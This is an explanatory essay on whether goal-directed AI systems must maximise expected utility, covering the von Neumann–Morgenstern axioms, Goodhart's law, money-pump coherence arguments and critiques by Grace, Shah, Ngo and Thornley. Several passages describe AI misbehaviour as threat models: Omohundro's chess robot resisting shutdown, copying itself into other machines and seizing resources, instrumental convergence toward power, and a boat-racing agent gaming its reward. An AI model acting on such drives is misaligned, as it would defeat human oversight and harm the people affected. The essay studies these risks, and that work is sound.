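# Goal-directed systems that do not maximise expected utility, and the arguments from Goodhart's law

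## Goals, expected utility and Goodhart's law

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent that follows it assigns a number to each possible outcome, weights that number by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest total. Economists and philosophers developed the theory with people in mind. From about 2007, writers on the risks of advanced AI used it to predict how machines far more capable than people would behave. Their predictions raise the question of whether a system that pursues goals well must maximise expected utility.

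People seem to pursue goals without maximising expected utility. Some are very successful, yet their choices don't fit any fixed utility function very well. People have still argued about AI risk as if goal-directed systems must be maximisers, partly because this is convenient. Anyone who knows a maximiser's utility function and beliefs can work out what it will do, even before it is built. The philosopher Adam Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* sets out, and then examines, another reason. The argument is that an agent that does not maximise expected utility will accept some series of trades that guarantees it a loss (a "money pump"), and that sophisticated systems are unlikely to be so easy to exploit, so they are likely to be maximisers. Arguments of this kind are called coherence arguments. They are hard to judge without first settling what "goal" and "maximiser" mean, because both words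 have been used in several senses at once.

### Systems with goals

A system is goal-directed if its behaviour tends to bring about certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. A thermostat is a minimal example, since it keeps a room near the same temperature on warm and cold days. A consequentialist system is a goal-directed system that selects its actions by their predicted consequences. (The term does not refer here to the ethical theory.) A chess program that searches through possible continuations before it moves is consequentialist, whereas a thermostat reacts to the temperature without predicting anything.

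Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, places goal-directed systems on a rough spectrum. It runs from a thermostat, through one that also opens and closes the windows intelligently, to a machine that takes every well-priced opportunity to make the room 68 degrees, including buying research and building "a vast mining empire". Grace calls anything that pushes toward a goal without being a utility maximiser a pseudo-agent. Exact maximisation is computationally intractable, so on this definition every physical system with goals is a pseudo-agent, humans included. The interesting difference between them is how close they come to the far end of the spectrum. A pseudo-agent can tend to bring about some outcome and still pass up a good opportunity to do so.

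### Expected utility and the four axioms

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to express how strongly an agent prefers each one. The expected utility of an option A is

EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

where the sum runs over all outcomes o, P(o | A) is the probability of o if the agent chooses A, and U(o) is the utility of o. An expected utility maximiser always picks the option with the highest EU, under one fixed U.

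The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* has an example with three holidays. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. To find out how far apart they are for her, we can ask what chance of Cardiff would make a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as good as a certain trip to Bangkok. If she answers 3/4, and Amsterdam counts as 0 and Cardiff as 1, then Bangkok is worth 0.75. Suppose someone then offers to swap her Bangkok ticket for a draw with an 80% chance of Cardiff and a 20% chance of Amsterdam. The draw is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so a maximiser swaps. If the chance of Cardiff were 70%, she would keep the ticket.

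The zero point and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. If Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok comes out at 4 and the 80% draw at 4.2, so the choice stays the same. The relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes do affect the choice, and a ranking alone does not determine them. For example, an even chance of outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, which beats the average of 2.5 for an even chance of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the ranking the same but raises the second average to 5, which makes the second gamble the better one.

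In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern justified evaluating lotteries by expected utility, starting from preferences rather than numerical utilities. The usual modern statement of their argument uses four axioms.

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good. Preferences are incomplete if the agent neither ranks some pair nor regards the two as equal. It is doubtful, for instance, that everyone must be able to compare making two more people literate with letting two more people reach the age of sixty.
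- Transitivity: if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. The traveller's 3/4 is such a lottery. The axiom excludes an outcome so terrible that no chance of it, however tiny, is worth running for an ordinary gain.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same chance of the same third thing does not change which is better. Someone who prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam must also prefer a coin toss between Bangkok and Cardiff to a coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff.

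By the theorem, if an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy all four, some utility function represents them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines "represents" to mean that the agent finds lottery L₁ at least as good as L₂ if and only if EU(L₁) ≥ EU(L₂). The function is unique apart from its zero point and unit.

The theorem is conditional on the axioms and does not show that capable agents satisfy them. The coherence arguments are meant to show that. The theorem also places no limit on what the outcomes may be, which matters a good deal.

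### Three meanings of "maximiser"

Someone who calls a system an expected utility maximiser may be making any of these claims:

- The system computes expected utilities and acts on the results.
- An observer can describe the system's behaviour as if it did.
- The system has one simple, stable utility function over states of the world, such as the number of paperclips in existence, and acts to maximise it.

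The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem supports only the claim that a rational agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. Encyclopedia.com's *Decision Theory* states that expected utility is a way of assessing the results of decision procedures and need not be the procedure itself. A rational agent may not even have the concept of expected utility. A program could also compute expected utility without maximising it, for example by calculating it for every option and then choosing at random among the ten best.

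The "as if" claim is also much weaker than the claim about a simple, stable function. For example, a clockwork toy that turns left at every wall perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to every history of the world in which it does so and 0 to every other history. This description is true but useless, because nobody could have written the function down without already knowing what the toy does. To predict anything new, the function has to be simpler than the behaviour and stay the same when circumstances change. The alarming predictions about AI require a function of that kind, defined over the state of the world.

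The essay *Why you must maximize expected utility* connects the axioms to goals by arguing that an agent with a consistent direction in which it tries to steer the future must be an expected utility maximiser. This follows fairly easily if "consistent direction" already means a complete and stable ranking of futures. The dispute is over whether capable systems have such a ranking.

### Looking ahead without maximising, and the reverse

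Consequentialism and maximisation are easy to treat as one property, since the textbook maximiser has both. Each can exist without the other.

Suppose someone works out the move with the highest expected utility for every position in noughts and crosses and stores the answers in a table. The game has fewer than 6,000 reachable positions. A machine that looks up the position and plays the stored move maximises expected utility perfectly within the game, but it never looks ahead, because all the planning was done when the table was filled in. Grace describes a similar machine, made of a huge number of "if X then Y" reflexes. It might tidy a house reliably, but there would be no reason to expect it to find strange new ways to get the house tidy. The table shows that maximising expected utility is logically separate from looking ahead. It is no evidence that anyone could build a very capable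 machine that way, since nobody could list in advance all the situations that arise in a richer environment.

Suppose three friends must agree on a holiday, and each forecasts carefully how every trip would go. Ann ranks Cardiff first, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Ben ranks Bangkok first, then Amsterdam, then Cardiff. Cara ranks Amsterdam first, then Cardiff, then Bangkok. They decide by majority vote. Cardiff beats Bangkok two to one, Bangkok beats Amsterdam two to one, and Amsterdam beats Cardiff two to one. The group chooses by predicted consequences, but its preferences form a cycle, so no utility function represents them. If the friends required unanimity instead, the cycle would disappear, but the group would be unable to rank any two destinations, because the friends disagree about every pair. They could solve both problems by giving each person's utility a fixed weight and maximising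 the weighted sum, but choosing by predicted consequences doesn't require them to do so.

### Goodhart's law

The other idea central to this debate comes from monetary policy. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any pattern economists find in the statistics tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Later writers generalised the remark to proxies, which are measurable or specifiable stand-ins for what someone values, as exam marks are for learning. In this general form, Goodhart's law is that a proxy tends to stop tracking the real target once someone optimises the proxy.

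*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. In the paper's setup, a regulator cares about a goal G but sees only a metric M, and keeps only the states of the world in which M passes some threshold.

Noise in the metric is enough to cause regressional Goodhart. If M = G + noise, states with a high M tend to have both a high G and a lucky error. The top scorer in an entrance exam is probably able, and probably also had a good day. If G and the noise are independent and normally distributed around zero with equal spread, a state with M = 4 has an expected G of 2. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric. It is closely related to the optimiser's curse, the tendency of the option with the highest estimated value to be overestimated. It is also the mildest of the four types, at least in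 this simple model, because a higher M still means a higher expected G. The regulator therefore still gains by selecting harder, but gets less G than M indicates.

Extremal Goodhart is worse, because selecting for extreme values of M moves the world out of the region in which anyone has observed how M relates to G. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, and its readings then stop predicting damage in the usual way. Similarly, a simple curve fitted to mid-range data predicts badly when extrapolated to values where the terms it leaves out dominate.

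In causal Goodhart, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the measure M and the goal. This can happen even if the regulator understood the original relationship perfectly. For example, if enough windmills are built where a model predicts strong wind, they change the wind. Similarly, a teacher who alters the marks on a test changes M but not what the students have learned.

Adversarial Goodhart involves other agents with their own aims. The usual example is a story from colonial India, possibly apocryphal, in which the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

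Manheim and Garrabrant note that how much all these effects matter depends on how much optimising power someone applies to the proxy, which is why they think the subject is critical for AI. The utility function that engineers write for a machine, or try to train into it, is itself a proxy for what the engineers want. A maximiser increases that proxy as far as it can.

### The argument for catastrophe

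The standard argument for catastrophic risk from AI brings these ideas together. The version below combines Grace's outline with the one in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024). They advise reading such arguments as aiming at plausibility rather than proof.

1. Developers will build AI systems far more capable than humans. Competition between companies and between governments will push them to do so even if the risks are real.
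2. These systems will be goal-directed. Goal-directed systems are useful, training may produce them without anyone intending it, and coherence arguments suggest that systems with some goal-directedness will acquire more. *Maximisation enters here, through the coherence arguments.*
3. Their goals will differ from what people want. Designers once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it steered in circles collecting points instead of winning the race. *Maximisation enters here as well, if the claim is that even small differences are disastrous.*
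4. Very different goals give reason to seek the same means, such as resources, influence and survival. This is the claim of instrumental convergence. *Maximisation enters here most heavily, in the step from having a reason to seek power to acting on it whenever that would help.*
5. Systems this capable would succeed in gaining power, at the expense of humans.
6. So the likely result is a catastrophe for humanity.

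Grace illustrates the fourth premise with two people, one who wants everything to be red and one who wants everything to be a cube. Their goals are compatible, since everything could be a red cube. But if both are maximisers and energy is scarce, each has a reason to take the other's share. A mere tendency to paint things red would not create that conflict. Even for a maximiser, the conclusion follows only if the utility function puts enough weight on the distant future. Grace points out that someone playing chess against the clock, who wants above all to win that one game, has no reason to stop and gather resources for better chess later.

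The second premise is therefore easier to defend than the inference drawn from it. Usefulness to customers is a reason to expect goal-directed systems of some sort, possibly quite weak pseudo-agents. But instrumental convergence leads to catastrophe only if the systems pursue their goals with something close to a maximiser's consistency. Grace objects that "goal-directed" refers to both kinds of system in the argument.

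## The case that capable goal-seekers become maximisers

Grace's objection would matter much less if goal-directed systems tended to become maximisers as they grew more capable. Developers could then start with fairly weak pseudo-agents and still end up with the systems the argument for catastrophe assumes. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company was working on self-improving AI, made an early case that this would happen.

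Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, started from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory but didn't base his argument on their axioms. He granted that it is hard to argue that an AI which evolved in some complicated way must obey a particular list of axioms. It is easier, he said, to argue that breaking them creates vulnerabilities, where a system uses up time, space, matter or usable energy and gains nothing by its own standards. For example, someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will keep driving in a circle.

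Animals have vulnerabilities too. A bird once mistook its reflection in the bumper of Omohundro's car for a rival and attacked it every day for a month. Natural selection would remove this habit only if birds lived among shiny bumpers for generations. A system that can inspect and change itself can look for such weaknesses before it meets the situations that expose them, and it has a reason to fix the ones it finds. Omohundro concludes that self-improving systems will converge on the rational agent of economics, whether they begin as neural networks, theorem-provers or something else. He thinks this agent is a poor model of people but will be a much better model of AI.

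*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) opens with a chess-playing robot that resists being turned off, breaks into other machines to copy itself, and acquires resources without regard for anyone's safety. Nobody programs it to do these things, but it does them because almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and harder to reach after a shutdown. Omohundro also argues that self-improving systems would clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. This is stronger than the "as if" claim, since such a system would contain an actual utility function.

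### How an inconsistent agent loses money

The cost of a preference cycle is easy to calculate. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes an agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces, and quinces to apples. Suppose it starts with an apple and $1.00, and will pay a penny for any swap it prefers.

- It pays a penny to swap the apple for a quince, and has $0.99.
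- It pays a penny to swap the quince for a pear, and has $0.98.
- It pays a penny to swap the pear for an apple, and has $0.97.

The agent now has the fruit it started with and three cents less. After 33 rounds it has an apple and one cent, though it never accepted a trade it thought was bad. No utility function fits these preferences, because the apple's number would have to be higher than the pear's, the pear's higher than the quince's, and the quince's higher than the apple's.

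Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) calls this a dominated strategy, since keeping the apple and refusing to trade does strictly better. His essay, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, is probably the best-known statement of the coherence argument. He notes that the example doesn't show which fruit the agent should like best, as any consistent ranking would avoid the loss.

A violation of independence is harder to spot. Yudkowsky adapts a famous experiment, the Allais paradox, in which people choose between two pairs of gambles:

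- 1A is $1 million for certain. 1B is a 90% chance of $5 million and a 10% chance of nothing.
- 2A is a 50% chance of $1 million and a 50% chance of nothing. 2B is a 45% chance of $5 million and a 55% chance of nothing.

Most people prefer 1A to 1B, and most prefer 2B to 2A. Set the utility of getting nothing at 0. Then preferring 1A requires

U($1m) > 0.9 × U($5m)

and preferring 2B requires

0.45 × U($5m) > 0.5 × U($1m).

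Doubling both sides of the second line gives 0.9 × U($5m) > U($1m), which contradicts the first line. The second pair of gambles is the first pair played only if a coin lands heads, so by the independence axiom the preference should stay the same.

You can exploit someone with these preferences using a coin toss and a switch set to A. If the coin lands heads, they get nothing, and if it lands tails, they play 1A or 1B, depending on the switch. Before the toss they are in effect choosing between 2A and 2B, so they pay a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin then lands tails, they are choosing between 1A and 1B, so they pay another penny to move the switch back to A. They have spent two cents to end up with the gamble they already had. If the coin lands heads, they get nothing, as they would have anyway, and have lost a penny.

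An agent that maximises expected utility compares the value of the extra $4 million with that of the first $1 million. If the first million adds utility u and the extra four million add x, 1B is better when 0.9(u + x) > u, which means that x is more than a ninth of u. The same condition decides between 2A and 2B, so the agent picks A both times or B both times.

Inconsistent beliefs can also lead to certain losses. Suppose someone thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails, and is offered 0.8 apples if it lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple. They value the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they accept. They get 0.8 apples back whichever way the coin lands, so they are certain to lose a fifth of an apple.

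Yudkowsky argues that inconsistent choices can be wasteful even if nobody offers such trades. In his example, a hospital administrator has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If the administrator pays for the transplant and turns down ten such machines, he saves one life with money that could have saved thirty. To avoid this kind of waste, he has to spend as if each life had a consistent price, apart from complications with options too large for his remaining budget. He doesn't need to have a price in mind, and more than one may fit his choices. If he takes every option below $500,000 a life and rejects every option above $600,000, with nothing on offer in between, any price between those two figures fits.

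Yudkowsky says these examples are illustrations, not proofs. For uncertain choices, he thinks the real argument is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. In his summary, any rule for acting on observations either corresponds to Bayesian updating from some prior or is strictly dominated by a rule that does. He also relies on the number of such results, describing them as "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure". Critics deny that the theorems establish this, including in an essay titled *There are no coherence theorems*.

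No physical system has enough computation to check all its choices against each other, which is an obvious difficulty for the argument. Yudkowsky accepts this but points out that people would be the ones predicting the system's behaviour. A strong chess program makes mistakes, but a beginner can't say in advance which moves will be mistakes, so the beginner's best guess is that each move is a good one. Similarly, if a machine is much more capable than people and wastes resources only in ways they can't detect, people have no better model of it than a coherent agent. This argument needs much less than perfect coherence, and I think it is the most defensible version of the "as if" claim.

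### From exploitability to maximisation

The argument that Bales examines extends this reasoning to all four axioms. If violating any of them makes an agent exploitable, and sophisticated AI systems will not be exploitable, then those systems will satisfy all four and so act as if they were maximising expected utility. Bales denies both premises. The case for the second premise is that a lot of work goes into making AI systems competent. Engineers try to improve them directly, and companies keep and develop the systems that do well and drop the others. AI systems increasingly contribute too, for instance by generating training data or finding better training methods. If exploitable preferences make a system less competent, this work should tend to remove them.

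The conclusion is only that systems will behave as if they maximise expected utility, which is easier to defend than Omohundro's prediction about how systems will represent their goals. But "will not be exploitable" is an absolute claim, and the work that goes into a system might make it less exploitable without making it immune.

### A pressure toward coherence

A weaker version of the argument claims only that capable goal-seekers tend to become maximisers. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who had objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function, as the clockwork toy's does. Grace agrees, but thinks this settles less than it seems to, because coherence can make some kinds of behaviour more likely without ruling any out. Whether an agent is coherent also depends on its actual preferences,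 which an observer may not be able to infer from its behaviour.

Grace's example is an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week, and its user can't attend the morning classes it upgraded for. If the program's only goals are for its user to have a good membership and more money, and it weighs the two differently each time it compares them, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change. This is true even though an observer could invent a utility function that ranks this exact sequence of purchases highest.

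Grace sees three ways in which such waste could lead to more coherent systems. The agent might reform itself, its makers might reform it or select a more coherent one, or it might lose out to more coherent competitors. She also expects the reformed agent to resemble the original. Suppose an agent will sometimes trade 15 blue balls for a red one and sometimes trade a red one for 10 blue balls. It loses five blue balls each time it does both. The simplest repair is to settle on a rate in between, such as 12, and the agent is much more likely to do that than to acquire an elaborate desire for the exact sequence of trades it has been making. An agent with a fixed rate wastes less and so gets more of what it wants, which is why Grace thinks pressure toward coherence is usually also pressure toward stronger goal-directedness.

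Nobody knows how strong this pressure is. People still give inconsistent answers to the Allais gambles after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. Grace doesn't take much comfort from that, since well-designed computers have quickly done other things that took evolution a very long time. An AI Impacts page, whose primary author is Grace, lists conditions an agent would have to meet to reform itself. It must be able to detect the inconsistency and alter its own preferences, and the likely losses must be large enough to be worth the trouble. The agent must also treat the loss as a reason to change. It might instead conclude that losing the money was fine, because every trade along the way was an improvement.

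Even an agent that meets all these conditions could repair itself badly. Grace later gave the example of an agent that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples:

apples > bananas = oranges > pears > apples

The agent notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse. It tries to fix this by valuing them equally:

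apples > bananas = oranges = pears > apples

The agent's preferences still form a cycle. Someone can charge it a penny to swap an apple for a pear, exchange the pear for an orange and the orange for a banana at no charge, and then charge another penny to swap the banana for an apple. The agent loses two cents a round instead of three, but can still lose all its money. It could have broken the cycle by ranking pears above oranges, or apples above pears. Grace guesses that repairs which fail like this are rarer than repairs which help, but says she doesn't know. So the pressure toward coherence could be real without turning a particular agent into a maximiser of anything sensible.

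### What the theorems assume about goals

Grace's argument applies only to systems that already have something like preferences. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, thinks the original argument had a similar condition. She reads Yudkowsky as saying that the theorems show that *if* an agent is goal-directed, expected utility maximisation is the right mathematical model of it, not that they show a system has goals.

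Kosoy gives a different reason to expect goal-directed agents. To protect themselves from dangerous AI, people may need systems that can make sophisticated long-term plans for the physical world, and she regards such planning as goal-directed almost by definition. But she agrees with Shah that calling an agent a maximiser is empty without some restriction on the utility function, and she thinks the standard theorems make the wrong assumptions for studying goals. Her preferred model of learning agents doesn't look much like expected utility maximisation.

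One such restriction is to let the utility function depend only on how things end up. John Wentworth and David Lorell study this restriction in a very simple setting in *A simple toy coherence theorem*. At each step, the current state of the world and the agent's action determine the next state, without any randomness. Only the final state has any value. A policy specifies the agent's action for each state and time. Wentworth and Lorell prove that some policies aren't optimal for any assignment of values to final states, except the trivial one in which all final states are equally good.

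Suppose a robot can drive between any two of three towns, A, B and C, in a day, and only its location on the last day matters. Its policy is always to stay where it is. When it starts in A, it stays there though it could have gone to B, so the policy is optimal only if A is at least as good as B. When it starts in B, it stays there too, so B must be at least as good as A. The two must therefore be equally good. The same reasoning applies to C, so the policy is optimal only if all three towns are equally good.

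The general proof works backwards from the last step. The value of being in a state S at time t is the value of the best state that the agent can reach next:

V(S, t) = max V(S′, t + 1), over all states S′ reachable from S in one step

If the policy sometimes picks A over B and sometimes B over A at the same time step, with both available, it can be optimal only if V(A, t) = V(B, t). The final state that the policy reaches from A must then be exactly as good as the one it reaches from B. If X must equal Y and Y must equal Z, then X must equal Z, so when these equalities connect every final state, all final states must be equally good. Wentworth and Lorell show that if the equalities don't connect every final state, some non-trivial assignment of values makes the policy optimal.

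The proof involves no trader and no money, which supports Yudkowsky's view that exploitation is only a way of dramatising the problem. The proof also explains why the clockwork toy's utility function seems like a cheat. If the agent can get value at every step, any policy is optimal for some set of values, because we can assign value to whatever the agent does. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that coherence is a nontrivial requirement for agents that care mainly about distant results. They add that the theorem extends easily to approximately optimal policies.

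But the theorem excludes very little. Suppose the robot stays put in A and B but always leaves C for A. This policy is optimal for a robot that values A and B equally and C less, so it passes the test, although the robot's only goal is to avoid one town. Wentworth and Lorell say that the proof fails completely once the agent is uncertain about which state it is in, as any real agent would be. They also assume that the agent values final states, so the theorem can't show that capable systems will value them.

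Training might justify that assumption. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a system according to how well it does, often judged by the result at the end of a task. A strategy that wastes effort going in circles then tends to score worse, and training tends to remove it. This is an empirical reason to expect systems to have goals about outcomes, and it depends on how developers train them.

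### No slack for a mistaken goal

People who hold this view care about maximisation mainly because it makes mistakes in the utility function more harmful. Part of the reason is what Omohundro calls the resource balance principle. A body has limited room for a heart and lungs. If a slightly larger heart would do more good than the lung tissue it displaced, the body would be better off with the larger heart. In the best arrangement, a little more space would do equal good for either organ. The same applies to how a machine divides its memory, energy or land. By the same reasoning, something that adds nothing to the utility function gets no resources if anything that does add to it could use them.

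Suppose an AI system has 100 hectares to divide between farmland, housing and a wetland. Its designers care about all three but left the wetland out of the utility function, which is √f + √h, where f and h are the hectares of farmland and housing. Utility is highest, at about 14.14, with 50 hectares of each. If the system kept 10 hectares of wetland, it would have 45 hectares for each of the other uses, and utility would be about 13.42, or 5% lower. Keeping a single hectare would reduce utility by only about 0.5%, but a maximiser would drain that hectare too, because any increase in utility is enough reason to do so. A weaker pseudo-agent might farm and build quite successfully without ever draining the wetland, so the designers' mistake might never matter.

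This is why people who hold this view aren't reassured by goals that sound harmless. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, Yudkowsky claims that most AIs would be extremely dangerous merely because they were indifferent to one or more human values. He also argues that optimising for a goal tends to select for the errors in it, a problem he calls Goodhart's curse. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a similar worry, that a system with a harmless goal could do serious harm as a side effect of pursuing it. They find the arguments for this intuitively compelling but mostly philosophical.

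The wetland example requires the system to keep going until no gain is left, however small. It doesn't require the system to be hostile or the designers to be careless about most things, since they got two of the three terms right. The coherence arguments are supposed to show that capable systems will tend to keep going in this way.

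## The case that pursuing goals requires no utility function

Critics of the coherence arguments deny that a machine needs a utility function to pursue goals, or that knowing it had one would tell us much about what it will do. They don't generally deny that some machines will pursue goals.

### A utility function for any behaviour

The objection that Grace was answering comes from Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Suppose we know an agent's whole policy, meaning the action it would take after any possible history of the world. We can then define

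U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

This generalises the clockwork toy's utility function. The agent gets 1 at every step, and any other policy gets less. The same definition works for a robot that only twitches, an agent that always takes the action whose name starts with "A", and one that follows a list of random actions. Nobody can exploit any of them. It is hard to see what exploiting the twitching robot would involve, since it doesn't seem to have any preferences.

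The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem still has content, because most of its axioms concern choices between lotteries. But someone who watches a single history unfold, with no chance involved, never sees the agent make such a choice. The only remaining requirement is that preferences over histories be transitive, and we can always meet it by ranking the history that happened above the ones that didn't.

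Bales applies the same reasoning to an agent that pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple. If the agent wants a banana at time 1, a carrot at time 2 and an apple at time 3, its preferences violate no axiom.

Shah argues that the twitching robot could even be intelligent. It might have an accurate model of the world and know how to bring about all sorts of outcomes, without this knowledge affecting how it twitches. He agrees that nobody would build such a machine, but that is a fact about the people who build machines and doesn't follow from coherence. Shah does expect a system with an explicit utility function to be goal-directed in most cases, because an explicit function has to be fairly simple.

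Shah makes a similar point about utility functions that are slightly wrong. Suppose a function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to others, and by mistake assigns 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. Nothing terrible follows. The designers in the wetland example made a different sort of mistake by leaving out a whole category of things they cared about. Shah accepts that such an omission could be catastrophic, but only in a system that already has goals.

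One reply is to ask which systems are worth describing as maximisers. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (Ronny Fernandez, 2019) compares two programs for predicting the twitching robot. The first prints "twitch" repeatedly. The second models the whole world and picks the action that maximises a function assigning 1 to whatever the twitches actually cause. The second program is much longer but predicts nothing more. Describing a chess program as a maximiser does help predict it, because the easiest way to predict its next move is usually to ask what you would do if you were trying to win.

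Fernandez suggests that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour models it as an expected utility maximiser. He expects most such systems to seek things like computing power and survival. If we know a system's goal better than we know its habits, we can best predict its behaviour by imagining that we had that goal, and we would often want those things.

Shah replied that this proves too much, because for many people without technical expertise, the best available model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, yet they needn't worry that it will take over the world. One response was that the definition is meant to include harmless things like mice, and that a system becomes more dangerous as the best model of it becomes a more powerful optimiser. Another commenter pointed out that the definition is hard to use in advance. To know whether a proposed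 AI is best described as a maximiser, we would have to work out how it will behave, and by then we could check directly whether it will deceive us. Appealing to simplicity makes "maximiser" a meaningful description again, but we still can't use it to predict which machines will fit that description.

The other common restriction makes the utility function depend only on the state of the world, as Wentworth and Lorell do in their toy theorem. Richard Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, argues that this restriction must be justified separately. No coherence theorem requires utility to depend on snapshots of the world instead of the whole course of events, and he knows of no compelling argument that advanced systems will have preferences only over snapshots.

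Many reasonable goals depend on how events unfold, not just on the state of the world at one moment. Suppose you want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. The state of the world at the end may not contain enough information to settle whether you succeeded, since the records might be lost or forged. Someone who wants to play a whole song wouldn't be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Ngo thinks that people who follow moral rules, or try to act virtuously, also care about how events unfold, and that almost everyone does this to some extent.

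Ngo also objects that nobody ever returns to exactly the same state. A traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco looks inconsistent, but is now older and remembers the trip. If such differences count, the traveller is in a new state, and no series of choices could reveal an inconsistency. We can find one only by ignoring details that people think unimportant, and no theorem requires a machine to ignore the same details. Ngo concludes that it would be better to stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and talk instead about goal-directedness, which is openly subjective. He later lost confidence in the definitions he had used, but still stands by the essay's broad argument.

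Philosophers who defend expected utility as a general rule of choice face the same difficulty. A money pump needs the same outcome to appear at several points in a series of choices. Schwarz points out in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* that this may be impossible if outcomes must include everything the agent cares about and the agent cares about how it got there. He suggests considering someone who cares only about money. If a decision rule leads this person into avoidable losses, it is a bad rule for them, so it can't be the one correct rule for everybody, if there is one. Schwarz thinks expected utility maximisation is plausibly the simplest rule that passes such tests.

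Even if this works, it shows how an agent should choose, and we could use it to predict a machine's behaviour only if we knew what the machine cared about. Bales similarly concludes that expected utility theory is informative about AI only once we limit the utility functions a system could have, which requires knowing something about real systems. The coherence argument was attractive because it seemed to make such knowledge unnecessary.

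### Options an agent cannot rank

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that a coherent agent may have no utility function, whereas the critics so far have allowed that it has one, however useless. In his essay *There are no coherence theorems*, he examines the results cited to show that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to choose a dominated strategy, and finds that none of them shows this.

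The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage, and of Bolker and Jeffrey connect expected utility to sets of axioms and do not concern losses. Cox's theorem is only about degrees of belief. Dutch book arguments do involve guaranteed losses, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky regards as the real argument, does concern dominated strategies, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. Thornley adds that Omohundro overlooked completeness.

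Thornley argues that an agent's preferences can be incomplete even though it always has to choose something. An agent can lack a preference between two options because it is indifferent or because it has a gap in its preferences, and only a gap violates completeness. We can tell which it is by improving one option slightly. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten $1 bills will prefer whichever pot gets an eleventh. Someone with a gap in their preferences between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might still prefer neither if the egg came with a dollar.

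An agent with a gap in its preferences can seem exploitable. For example, it might prefer the egg plus a dollar (A) to the egg alone (A−), but be unable to rank either against the album (B).

- It starts with A, and someone offers to swap it for B. It doesn't prefer A to B, so it may accept.
- Someone then offers to swap B for A−. It doesn't prefer B to A−, so it may accept again.

The agent has lost a dollar, but its preferences never compelled it to make both swaps, since it could have kept B. Thornley suggests that such agents could refuse any option that is worse than one they have already turned down. Having turned down A, the agent would then refuse A− and keep B.

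He also shows that the policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent gives up A for a later choice only if that choice includes something that isn't worse than A, so the policy always leaves it something to choose. The policy also never makes it take an option C when it would prefer a forbidden option D. The policy forbids D only because D is worse than A. If C were worse than D, C would also be worse than A, and the policy would forbid C as well.

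The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has a money pump for completeness that is meant to compel the agent. He assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen. On that assumption, the agent that holds B can't have a reason to refuse A− just because A was once available. Thornley replies that, whether or not rationality requires this, the argument about AI depends on a prediction of how machines will behave. We can easily imagine a machine that takes account of what it has turned down, especially as doing so protects it from the money pump. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with gaps in its preferences.

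Some early responses were hostile. One commenter objected that the cited theorems obviously exist, and that a powerful AI could satisfy the axioms in every situation except one that never comes up. Its preferences would then fit no utility function, but this would hardly matter. The commenter also challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and economically useful system with incomplete preferences that wasn't obviously silly. Thornley replied that he was denying the weaker claim that every agent that isn't a maximiser will choose a dominated strategy in at least *some* situation. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness does work when the aim is to model AI systems' behaviour, though he doesn't argue for this at length.

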